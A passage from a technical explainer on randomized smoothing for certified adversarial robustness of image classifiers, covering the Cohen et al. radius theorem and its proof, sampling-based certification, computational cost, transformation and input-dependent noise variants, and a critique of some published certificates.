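The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns each other class with probability at most pB, where pB is no larger than pA. Then g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

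R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The other classes have a combined probability of at most 1 − pA, so setting pB = 1 − pA is always valid and simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, this gives a radius of 0.64. If no other class has a probability above 0.05, the full formula gives 0.73.

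The theorem holds for a base classifier of any size or design. A network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise at the same level σ to the training images.

### The proof

For a fixed alteration δ, let X be a noisy copy of x and Y a noisy copy of x + δ. The defender knows that f returns A on X with probability at least pA, and needs to know how small the probability that f returns A on Y could be.

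The density of Y at a point z, divided by the density of X at the same point, is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases in that direction. The points where the ratio is at most some value t therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The worst base classifier for the defender returns A on exactly such a half-space. To see why, choose t so that X falls in the half-space S with probability exactly pA, and let H be any other region that contains X with probability at least pA. Points in H but not in S have a ratio above t, and points in S but not in H have a ratio of at most t. It follows that

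P(Y ∈ H) − P(Y ∈ S) ≥ t [P(X ∈ H) − P(X ∈ S)] ≥ 0.

So no region that satisfies the condition on X has a lower probability under Y than S does. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests. The same bound holds if the base classifier is itself random.

The next step is to calculate the probability that Y falls in S. Along the direction of δ, the position of X is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary of S lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖₂, or ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations. Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least

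Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The same argument in the other direction shows that any other class has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ) on Y. Class A remains the most probable class if Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ, which rearranges to ‖δ‖₂ < R.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, an attacker who moves the input by 0.5 shifts the noise distribution by one standard deviation. The probability of class A is then still at least Φ(0.28), or 61%. This lower bound falls to one half at a distance of 0.64, so the prediction is guaranteed only for smaller shifts.

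The noise vector is far longer than any alteration δ it protects against. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is usually around 1. The proof depends only on the noise component along δ, which has standard deviation σ, and almost all of the noise's length lies in directions perpendicular to δ.

### When the radius is exact and when it is too small

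Proving a radius larger than R requires knowing more about f than pA and pB. For any alteration longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier from half-spaces that has exactly these probabilities at x, but for which the alteration changes g's output.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the theorem gives the true distance to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, the boundary is 1.6 away from the input (3, 1). Noise of level σ leaves the class unchanged with probability Φ(1.6/σ), or 94.5% when σ = 1. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(1.6/σ)) = 1.6, whatever the noise level.

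For other classifiers the radius can be far too small. For example, suppose the input has a single coordinate, σ = 1, and f returns class −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and class +1 everywhere else. Noisy copies of x = 0 fall in the middle band 46% of the time, and those of any other input fall there less often. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 everywhere, and no attack can change its output. But pA at x = 0 is only 0.54, so the theorem certifies a radius of just 0.1. Cohen and colleagues show that examples of this kind can make the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

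### The Lipschitz view

The proof also shows how fast the smoothed probabilities can change as the input moves. Write p(x) for the probability that f returns a particular class on a noisy copy of x. The bounds above amount to

|Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂/σ.

The map from x to Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most 1/σ times the distance between their inputs. Cohen and colleagues attribute this more general result to Levine and colleagues and to Salman and colleagues, who published it after the theorem first circulated.

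Suppose class A has a probability of 0.99, for which Φ⁻¹ is 2.33. Moving the input by σ reduces this value by at most 1, so the probability stays above 0.90. Moving it by 2σ leaves a probability of at least 0.62, and the probability cannot fall to one half until the input has moved 2.33σ.

As the input moves, the value for class A falls and the value for its rival rises, each at a rate of at most 1/σ. The gap between them therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the initial gap by 2/σ gives R, as the theorem states.

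This version is often easier to use because Lipschitz constants multiply when one map follows another. It also applies to the probability of any event under Gaussian noise, including events that are not votes for a class.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from random samples. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure, which fails with probability at most α.

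1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a new, larger set of n noisy copies, normally 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability.
4. If the bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

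The defender has to choose the candidate class from separate samples because the confidence bound is valid only for a class fixed before the count. If the defender used the same votes to pick the winner and estimate its probability, chance could inflate the estimate. Picking the wrong class in the first step does little harm, since its lower bound will seldom exceed one half, and the procedure abstains when it doesn't.

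The procedure sets pB to one minus the lower bound on pA. Cohen and colleagues found that this weakens the certificate only slightly, because the votes that do not go to the winning class usually go to a single runner-up.

The confidence bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method. If the candidate receives k of n votes, the bound is the value of p at which getting k or more votes has probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make that outcome less likely.

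With σ = 0.5, n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and 99,000 votes for the candidate, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. If the defender knew that the true probability was 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%. With only 1,000 samples and the same share of votes, the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

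### The ceiling

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that pA is 1. If all n copies receive the same class, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), so the largest radius the procedure can return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | The same at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
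| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Taking ten times as many samples raises the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

The ceiling on the certifiable radius causes a sudden drop in certified accuracy. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at a radius of 2. Certifying larger radii with a reasonable amount of computation requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

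### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α comes only from the random noise draws. For any given input, including one an attacker has chosen, the procedure has at most an α chance of returning a class and a radius within which g is not constant, as long as the noise is freshly drawn.

When the confidence bound is right, no alteration inside the certified ball changes g's prediction, so an α of 0.001 does not mean that one alteration in a thousand succeeds there.

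A few certificates on a test set may be wrong, so published certified accuracies are approximate. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. In one of their experiments, the procedure returned the correct class and a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs. Their formula gives 99.9% confidence that the true figure for those photographs is at least 48%. The small number of photographs is a larger source of uncertainty, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

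A deployed system also has to estimate g's prediction from a limited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure for this, which returns the leading class if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up and otherwise abstains. The procedure returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

Attackers can exploit the option to abstain by looking for an alteration just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two classes almost tied. The certificate is still valid because g's prediction has not changed, but the system will often abstain. If abstentions are harmful, the defender could certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a fixed lead. Cohen and colleagues suggest this extension but do not develop it.

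### What certification costs

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On a single graphics card from 2018, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. At 110 seconds each, certifying the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take 64 days.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation because it needs far fewer votes. With 100 copies and σ = 0.25, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of the test photographs and classified 65% correctly. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1% and classified 69% correctly.

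*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, names two drawbacks of smoothing. Smoothing takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee is only probabilistic and takes more computation as the required confidence rises. The networks in the survey give a certificate with no failure probability from a single run, by dividing the winning score's lead over the runner-up by a known constant.

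The probabilistic guarantee seems a minor drawback. In the worked example above, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the radius by less than 1%. The computation required is a more serious drawback, especially for a system that has to certify every input it receives.

### A cheaper certificate with a weaker guarantee

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this sampling with a quick test, which runs the base classifier on the input with noise added once and approves the prediction if the score for that class is above a threshold.

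The defender sets the threshold using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled clean inputs, and runs the full smoothing certificate once on each. If the certificate covers an input, approving it cannot be a mistake, so only the remaining inputs count towards the error. The defender then picks the lowest threshold at which the test approves noisy copies of the remaining inputs rarely enough.

The test must err rarely enough even under attack. It approves an input with some probability under Gaussian noise, and in the Lipschitz view an alteration of size r can raise that probability by at most a known amount. To keep the error rate under attack below α, the rate on clean calibration inputs must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. 500 calibration inputs are too few to establish the last of these.

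The guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing. For future inputs, the probability that an attack changes the prediction and the test still approves it is at most α. This probability is an average over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise draws, so the guarantee does not apply to any particular input. The error rate can be higher than α for some classes, or for an unlucky calibration set. The clean inputs must also come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so an attacker may alter each input within the ball but must not be able to choose which clean inputs arrive.

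The α here is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of inputs, so an error rate of 5% would mean that almost 9% of approvals were wrong. The measured error rate was 2.3% of all inputs, or about 4% of approvals.

| ImageNet, ResNet-50, σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 | Full certificate | Quick test | Quick test, then full certificate if it rejects |
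|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs approved | 70.1% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Runs of the network per input | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |
| Guarantee | For each input | On average | On average |

Fifty of the 51 runs determine the predicted class, and the other decides approval. The third method approves slightly more inputs than the full certificate because its total includes the quick test's mistaken approvals. The quick test misses more inputs at larger radii. At r = 0.5, it approved 29% of inputs, compared with 55% for the full certificate.

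Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using it to audit large datasets, monitor robustness, or decide which inputs need the full certificate. An average guarantee suits these uses but not a phone's face lock, because whoever holds the phone chooses which faces to show it.

### Noise on an angle instead of on pixels

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes so many pixels that the ℓ2 size of the change is usually far larger than any certified radius. But a rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a defender can add the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. The system rotates the image by many random angles, classifies each copy and returns the most common class.

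*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves that the same theorem holds for a transformation ψ_β with parameter β, provided that applying it twice adds the parameters: ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_(β+γ)(x). An attacker who chooses γ then only shifts the centre of the noise on β. The rest of the proof is the same, and R now limits γ. For rotation with a noise level of 30 degrees and pA = 0.9, the radius would be 38 degrees.

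Some common transformations meet this condition. Changing the brightness adds a constant to every pixel, and the constants of two successive changes add up. Gaussian blur also qualifies if β is the square of the blur's width. Li and colleagues show that shifting an image qualifies when a reflection of the image fills the empty border, but not when the border is black. They also extend the theorem to other noise distributions and to some transformations whose parameters combine in other ways. For blur, whose parameter can only be positive, they get larger radii with exponential noise than with Gaussian noise.

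Rotating a digital image does not meet the condition. The rotated pixels do not line up with the grid, so the software interpolates between neighbouring values. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

A certificate for an ℓp ball around an altered input also covers the clean input if the alteration is smaller than the certified radius. Rotations lack this symmetry because rotating the received image back does not recover the original, so a certificate around the received image may not cover the clean one. Fischer and colleagues distinguish an individual guarantee, which the system can compute from the image it receives, from a distributional guarantee, which uses clean test images to estimate how often the system should resist attack on similar data.

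The defence handles the interpolation error by smoothing twice. It first finds a bound E on the ℓ2 distance between an image rotated in two steps and the same image rotated in one. It then adds pixel noise so that the inner classifier is constant within distance E, and takes the outer vote over random angles. To give a guarantee for an individual image, it works out the range of values each pixel of the unknown original could have had and bounds the error over all those possible originals.

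The inner classifier needs its own samples for every angle, so using 50 angles with 2,500 noisy copies each on ImageNet takes 125,000 runs of the network per image. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the bound E. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, it was 6% with a value of E meant to cover 99% of images, and 12% with a smaller value meant to cover 75%. It was 16% with a separate E for each test image and 200 angles. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was 50% with a value of E meant to cover 99% of images. These are corrected figures, since the first published version had a bug in its code.

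Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that their ImageNet certificates formally hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Calculating the largest interpolation error over all permitted angles took too much computation for large images, so they used the maximum over ten random angles instead. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they bounded the error over the whole range.

Li and colleagues certified rotations in 2021 without adding noise to the angle. They rotate the clean image by many closely spaced angles and compute an ordinary pixel-noise certificate for each rotated image. They then prove that every angle in between produces an image within the certified radius of one of these rotated images. The hard part is limiting how much the image can change between neighbouring angles, which they do with a Lipschitz bound.

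Their method achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for all rotations within 30 degrees in either direction, nearly twice the 16% that Fischer and colleagues achieved. But the calculation starts from the clean image, so the guarantee is distributional, and a system that receives a rotated photograph cannot use it to check its prediction for that photograph.

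## Transforming the input before the noise or after it

Before smoothing became common, many defences relied on a transformation alone. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested several transformations on ImageNet photographs, including JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation replaces a photograph with a smoother one that stays close to it. Quilting rebuilds the photograph from small patches from a database of clean images. The best of these defences stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the transformations' randomness and lack of a useful gradient.

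Neither missing gradients nor randomness stops an attacker who plans for it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences of this kind by substituting smooth approximations for the missing gradients and averaging over many random draws. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), total variance minimisation also slows the system down because it solves an optimisation problem for every input, and quilting lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

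A proof of robustness requires a limit on the distance between T(x) and T(x′), and a guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same over that distance. A transformation can provide only the limit. Even if T shrank every alteration to a tenth of its size, an ordinary network's prediction could still change over that smaller distance. Smoothing provides the guarantee, and the defender can apply T before or after adding the noise.

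### The two orders

Let h be the classifying network. The system takes a vote over h(T(x + ε)) if T comes after the noise, or over h(T(x) + ε) if T comes before it.

If the transformation T is applied after the noise, T and h together form the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the usual radius R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) applies to the original input even if T is random, discontinuous or has no known formula. Denoisers, which are networks that remove noise before classification, are applied in this order. However, T must work on noisy images and run on every noisy copy. For example, if T is total variance minimisation, certifying a photograph with 100,000 noisy copies requires solving 100,000 optimisation problems.

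A pre-noise transformation runs once, on an image without added noise. But the theorem now applies to T(x), so R is a distance between transformed images, whereas the attacker alters the original. The defender has to carry the guarantee back through T. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every point within R of T(x), so the system gives the same answer for every input that T sends there:

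certified set = all x′ with ‖T(x′) − T(x)‖₂ < R.

This set is the preimage of the ball around T(x). It is a valid certificate for any deterministic T, but it can have an awkward shape. A Lipschitz constant turns it into an ordinary radius. If T has Lipschitz constant L and ‖x′ − x‖₂ < R/L, then

‖T(x′) − T(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ < R,

so x′ is in the certified set. The set therefore contains the whole ball of radius R/L around x. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, give both results for filters on radio signals: the radius stays at R when the filter comes after the noise and becomes R/L when it comes before.

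In its standard form, total variance minimisation never increases the distance between two images, so L is at most 1 and a defender could use it before the noise without losing any radius, provided the random choices were removed. Quilting has no finite L, because a tiny change to the input can make the program pick a different stored patch. The preimage is still a valid certified set, but it may contain no ball around x. Rounding has the same problem.

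A small L alone does not make a system robust. If T divides every pixel value by 10, then L = 0.1 and the radius in the original image is 10R. But the same σ makes the noise ten times stronger relative to the image, so h will rarely achieve the same pA. Zhang and colleagues note that a smaller Lipschitz constant often comes with lower certified accuracy.

### Linear transformations

If T is linear, meaning that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, then

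T(x + ε) = Tx + Tε.

Whether T is applied before or after the noise, h receives Tx plus Gaussian noise. Only the covariance of the noise differs. This is the matrix that describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Applying T after adding noise of level σ gives the covariance σ²TTᵀ, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. Applying T before adding noise of level τ gives τ²I, where I is the identity matrix. For a suitable τ, the two are equal when TTᵀ is a multiple of I.

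Average pooling, for example, replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its mean, which halves the width and height of the image. If an attacker changes the four pixels of a block by a, b, c and d, the mean changes by (a + b + c + d)/4. The square of that change is at most (a² + b² + c² + d²)/4, with equality when all four changes are the same. Summing over all blocks and taking the square root gives L = 1/2.

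Suppose the defender pools first, then adds noise with σ = 0.25, and finds pA = 0.99. The radius in the pooled image is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, and in the original it is 0.58/0.5 = 1.16.

If the defender instead adds noise with σ = 0.5 and then pools, the mean of four independent noise values has a standard deviation of 0.5/√4 = 0.25. The blocks do not overlap, so their noise stays independent. The network h therefore receives the same distribution as before, and pA is again 0.99. The radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, the same as pooling first and dividing by L, so neither order gives more certified robustness.

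The preimage is larger than the ball of radius 1.16. Raising all four pixels of a block by 0.1 is a change of ℓ2 size 0.2 and moves the pooled value by 0.1. Raising two pixels by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.1 is a change of the same size, but it leaves the pooled value unchanged. The certified set includes changes of this second kind at any size. If fine texture separates the classes, some of those changes alter the true class while the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same, so the prediction is wrong for the changed image.

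Orthogonal projection also gives the same result in either order. It moves each input to the nearest point of a chosen subspace, such as the one spanned by the few hundred directions in which a set of images varies most. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) compares two systems. One projects x and then adds noise with standard deviation σ in every direction of the subspace and none outside it. The other adds ordinary noise to x and then projects.

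To prove that they are equivalent, we can rotate the coordinate axes so that the first r axes span the subspace. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, so its coordinates are still independent with standard deviation σ. Projecting now keeps the first r coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The second system therefore gives h the projected input plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in the first r coordinates and none in the others. The first system does the same, so each class gets the same share of the votes in both systems, whatever h is.

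The defender can add a projection layer to the front of the network and leave the smoothing code unchanged. The equivalence requires the first system to keep its noise within the subspace. If it added noise in all d directions after projecting, h would also receive noise in directions that no longer contain any of the image.

Awasthi and colleagues also extend the R/L rule to attackers limited in the ℓ∞ norm. They replace L with the largest ℓ2 change in T's output when the input changes by 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. For average pooling on an image of d numbers, this is √d/2, so the ℓ∞ radius in the example is 0.58/(√d/2) = 1.16/√d, which is about 0.021, or five grey levels, for a CIFAR-10 image. Pooling gains nothing here either, since converting the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 directly gives the same figure.

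### When the order matters

Many linear maps shrink some directions more than others. For example, a filter might keep the broad shapes in an image and reduce fine detail to a tenth of its strength. If the noise comes before the filter, the filter weakens the fine-grained noise along with the detail. If the noise comes after, the filter weakens only the detail, so h can use much less of it.

Weakening the detail does not enlarge the certified ball. For any linear T, a system that applies T after the noise can match one that applies T first and then adds noise of level τ.

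1. Add noise of level σ = τ/L to the original input, then apply T. The noise that comes out has a standard deviation of at most τ in every direction, because T stretches nothing by more than L.
2. Add extra Gaussian noise wherever it falls short, until the standard deviation is τ in every direction. The network h now sees the same distribution as in the pre-noise system, so pA is the same.
3. Treat T, the extra noise and h together as one random base classifier, which the theorem allows. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA) = τΦ⁻¹(pA)/L, the same as R/L.

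The defender can then try leaving out the extra noise, because that noise adds no protection inside the ball and will usually make classification harder. A pre-noise filter still has the advantages that it runs only once and that its preimage extends beyond the ball in the directions the filter shrinks most.

### Choosing the transformation for each input

A defender may want to sharpen blurred photographs and smooth grainy ones. Doing this after adding the noise causes no difficulty, because the system can choose whether to sharpen or smooth each noisy copy separately, and that choice becomes part of the base classifier.

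If a system chooses and applies a transformation before adding the noise, the choice and the transformation form a single map, and L has to hold for that whole map. Suppose the system inverts any photograph that is darker than average and leaves the others alone. Both options preserve distances, so each has L = 1. But an attacker can slightly darken a photograph that is just above the brightness threshold, and the system then classifies its negative. The combined map therefore has no finite L, and a defender who divided R by 1 would claim a false radius.

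### Choosing the noise level for each input

The best noise level σ also varies from image to image. An input close to the decision boundary needs little noise, or the vote will go to the wrong class. An input farther away can tolerate more noise, which raises the largest radius the system can certify. This is the motivation for letting σ depend on x.

The standard proof requires the noise to have the same spread at x and x + δ, because only then can the worst base classifier have a flat boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that when the spreads differ, the worst base classifier separates the inside of a ball from the outside.

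In high dimensions, such a classifier can make the certificate badly wrong, because the length of the noise reveals its level. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.5, the length of the noise is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. With σ = 0.45, the length is about 24.9. Suppose the system uses σ = 0.5 at x and σ = 0.45 at an almost identical neighbour x′, and the base classifier returns class A for anything more than 26.3 away from x and class B for anything closer. Then more than 99.99% of the noisy copies of x get A, and more than 99.99% of the noisy copies of x′ get B. The usual formula would give x a certified radius of about 2, even though the prediction changes at x′.

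Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level σ can fall between an input x and its neighbour before certification becomes impossible. If σ at the neighbour is below a certain fraction of σ at x, no certificate based only on pA can cover the neighbour, however close it is to x.

| Dataset | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 | pA = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
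| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, even a 1% drop in σ is too much. Keeping σ above the threshold is also not enough when the attacked input is some distance from the original, because the attacker then gains from the shift in the noise distribution as well as from its change in spread.

Súkeník and colleagues found that three of the four earlier proposals tuned σ separately for each test image and applied the ordinary formula, so their certificates were invalid. The fourth, by Wang and colleagues, divides the input space into regions as test images arrive, stores a fixed σ for each region and keeps every certified ball inside one region. Its certificates are valid, but its predictions depend on the order in which the images arrive. A face-recognition camera, for example, could not restart without losing the regions on which its earlier guarantees depend.

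### Two valid repairs

Súkeník and colleagues limit how fast σ can change. They require

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs, with a small constant r. At distance a from x, the noise level then lies between σ(x)e^(−ra) and σ(x)e^(ra). They prove that it is enough to check these two extremes, and the certified radius is the largest distance up to which neither extreme lets a rival class reach one half. With r = 0.01, the noise level can change by only about 1% over a distance of 1.

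In their design, σ grows with the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, on the assumption that isolated images are farther from the boundary. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified somewhat larger radii than constant noise when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. At a base level of 0.25, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.0%, compared with 79.2% for constant noise, a difference within the variation between runs. Numerical problems prevented the method's use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also concludes that the method does not notably improve certified accuracy.

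The newer repair lets σ change abruptly between inputs but proves that it is constant near the input being certified. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) train a second smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels, for example 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This classifier picks a level for each input, and they certify that the choice stays the same within some radius. They then run the main classifier at that level and certify its prediction in the usual way. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

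Every input inside the first radius gets the same σ, so the system there is identical to one with constant noise. The standard theorem would therefore prove the result just as well as the Lipschitz argument that Sun and colleagues use. The constant σ avoids the limits that Súkeník and colleagues found, though Sun and colleagues attribute this to the Lipschitz argument. Both certificates rely on sampling, so each gets half of the permitted failure probability.

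Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues report relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These gains are over the best earlier method with varying noise, which is an easier comparison than constant noise.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
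|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Constant σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each input, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing σ for each input gave a good compromise across radii, but at every radius in the table one of the constant noise levels did better, even though only the varying-noise system had a classifier fine-tuned for its noise. Constant noise would therefore be better for a defender who knows which radius matters, while varying the noise is more useful to someone who needs reasonable results at both small and large radii.

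### Different noise for each pixel

Noise can also vary between the coordinates of a single input. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, give pixel i its own noise level σᵢ and prove that the certified radius is

R = min(σᵢ) Φ⁻¹(pA).

This follows from the R/L rule. Dividing each coordinate by its σᵢ turns the uneven noise into standard noise of level 1, for which the radius is Φ⁻¹(pA). The division has a Lipschitz constant of 1/min(σᵢ), so the radius for the original input is min(σᵢ)Φ⁻¹(pA). The base classifier can undo the division before it classifies. The noise can also have a non-zero mean, because a fixed shift can be treated as part of the base classifier.

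The full certified set is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions with more noise. In their 2025 paper on asymmetric noise, Hong and colleagues therefore also report a volume-based measure, which replaces the smallest σᵢ with the geometric mean of all the σᵢ. This measure does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who chooses the direction of the change. For example, with noise levels of 0.1 and 10 in two coordinates, the geometric mean is 1, but the certificate allows a change of only 0.1Φ⁻¹(pA) in the first coordinate.

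Hong and colleagues choose the noise in one of three ways. The first is a fixed pattern, with less noise at the centre of the image than at its edges. The second is a single pattern learned for the whole dataset. The third is a small network, the generator, that takes each image as input and sets the level and mean of the noise at every pixel. The generator gives by far the best results, shown here by radius.

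| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Noise generated for each image | Best earlier method in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.25 | 97% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.25 | 65% | 23% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 66% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 50% | 44% |
| ImageNet, 3.5 | 38% | 19% |

The headline improvements are 142.5% on MNIST, 182.6% on CIFAR-10 and 121.1% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure uses the volume measure, and the improvement is 100% when measured by radius.

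### What the generated-noise certificate covers

Since the generator's noise depends on the image, it raises the same problem as a varying σ. Hong and colleagues accept that a certificate can fail if the noise changes between x and x + δ, so they generate the noise once, from the clean input x, and hold it fixed for every altered version. They prove that the prediction is then constant within the stated region. They also argue that smoothing always depends on the clean input, since the certificate concerns that input and uses class probabilities measured there. In their view, this makes it unnecessary to store noise settings as some earlier methods do.

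The result is correct when the noise is held fixed, but it describes a system that a defender cannot run. If g_x is the smoothed classifier whose noise is generated from x, the theorem proves that g_x(x′) = g_x(x). When an attacker submits x′, the defender does not have x, so the noise has to be generated from x′ and the system returns g_x′(x′). The theorem does not connect that answer to g_x(x). A defender who had a trusted copy of x could classify that copy directly.

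In ordinary smoothing, the defender can instead rely on a certificate around the received input. That does not help here, because a certificate computed at x′ proves that g_x′(x) = g_x′(x′), but on the clean input x the system would have used different noise and returned g_x(x). As Hong and colleagues point out, ordinary smoothing also measures its probabilities at one input. However, its proof depends on applying the same rule to every input.

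In an extreme case, the generator could contain an ordinary, undefended classifier k. For each image x, it sets the mean of the noise so that the noisy copies cluster around a stored, typical image of class k(x). The base classifier recognises nearly all of these copies, so pA is close to 1 and every image gets a large radius. The theorem still holds, because with the noise fixed, a small change to x moves the cluster only slightly. But the system's answer is always k(x), so despite the large certified radii, any attack that fools k also fools the system.

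The trained generators could behave like this, though nobody has shown that they do. Hong and Hong say that one purpose of the adjustable mean is to move an input towards the centre of its class, and the later paper reports that the generator produces large shifts to compensate for strong noise. The accuracies in the table therefore cannot be read as certified accuracies of the deployed system, or compared directly with those of ordinary smoothing.

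Hong and Hong consider an input that an attacker has altered before certification, and report that their method resists such attacks better than ordinary smoothing does. Their evidence is empirical, like that of Guo and colleagues for their transformations, so a stronger attack could overturn the result.

The fixed pattern and the dataset-wide pattern avoid the problem because neither depends on the image received. Their certificates are valid for a deployed system, but their gains are much smaller. Measured by radius, the dataset-wide pattern brought a modest improvement, while the fixed pattern helped slightly on some data and reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defender who wants noise suited to each image could adapt the method of Sun and colleagues, using a second smoothed classifier to pick from a short list of noise patterns and certify its choice.

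## Projecting the input onto fewer dimensions

A projection applies the same matrix to every image, so it avoids the problems of noise that depends on the input. It also removes anything an attacker adds in the directions it discards. How much this improves a certificate depends on whether one measures accuracy, radius or volume.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

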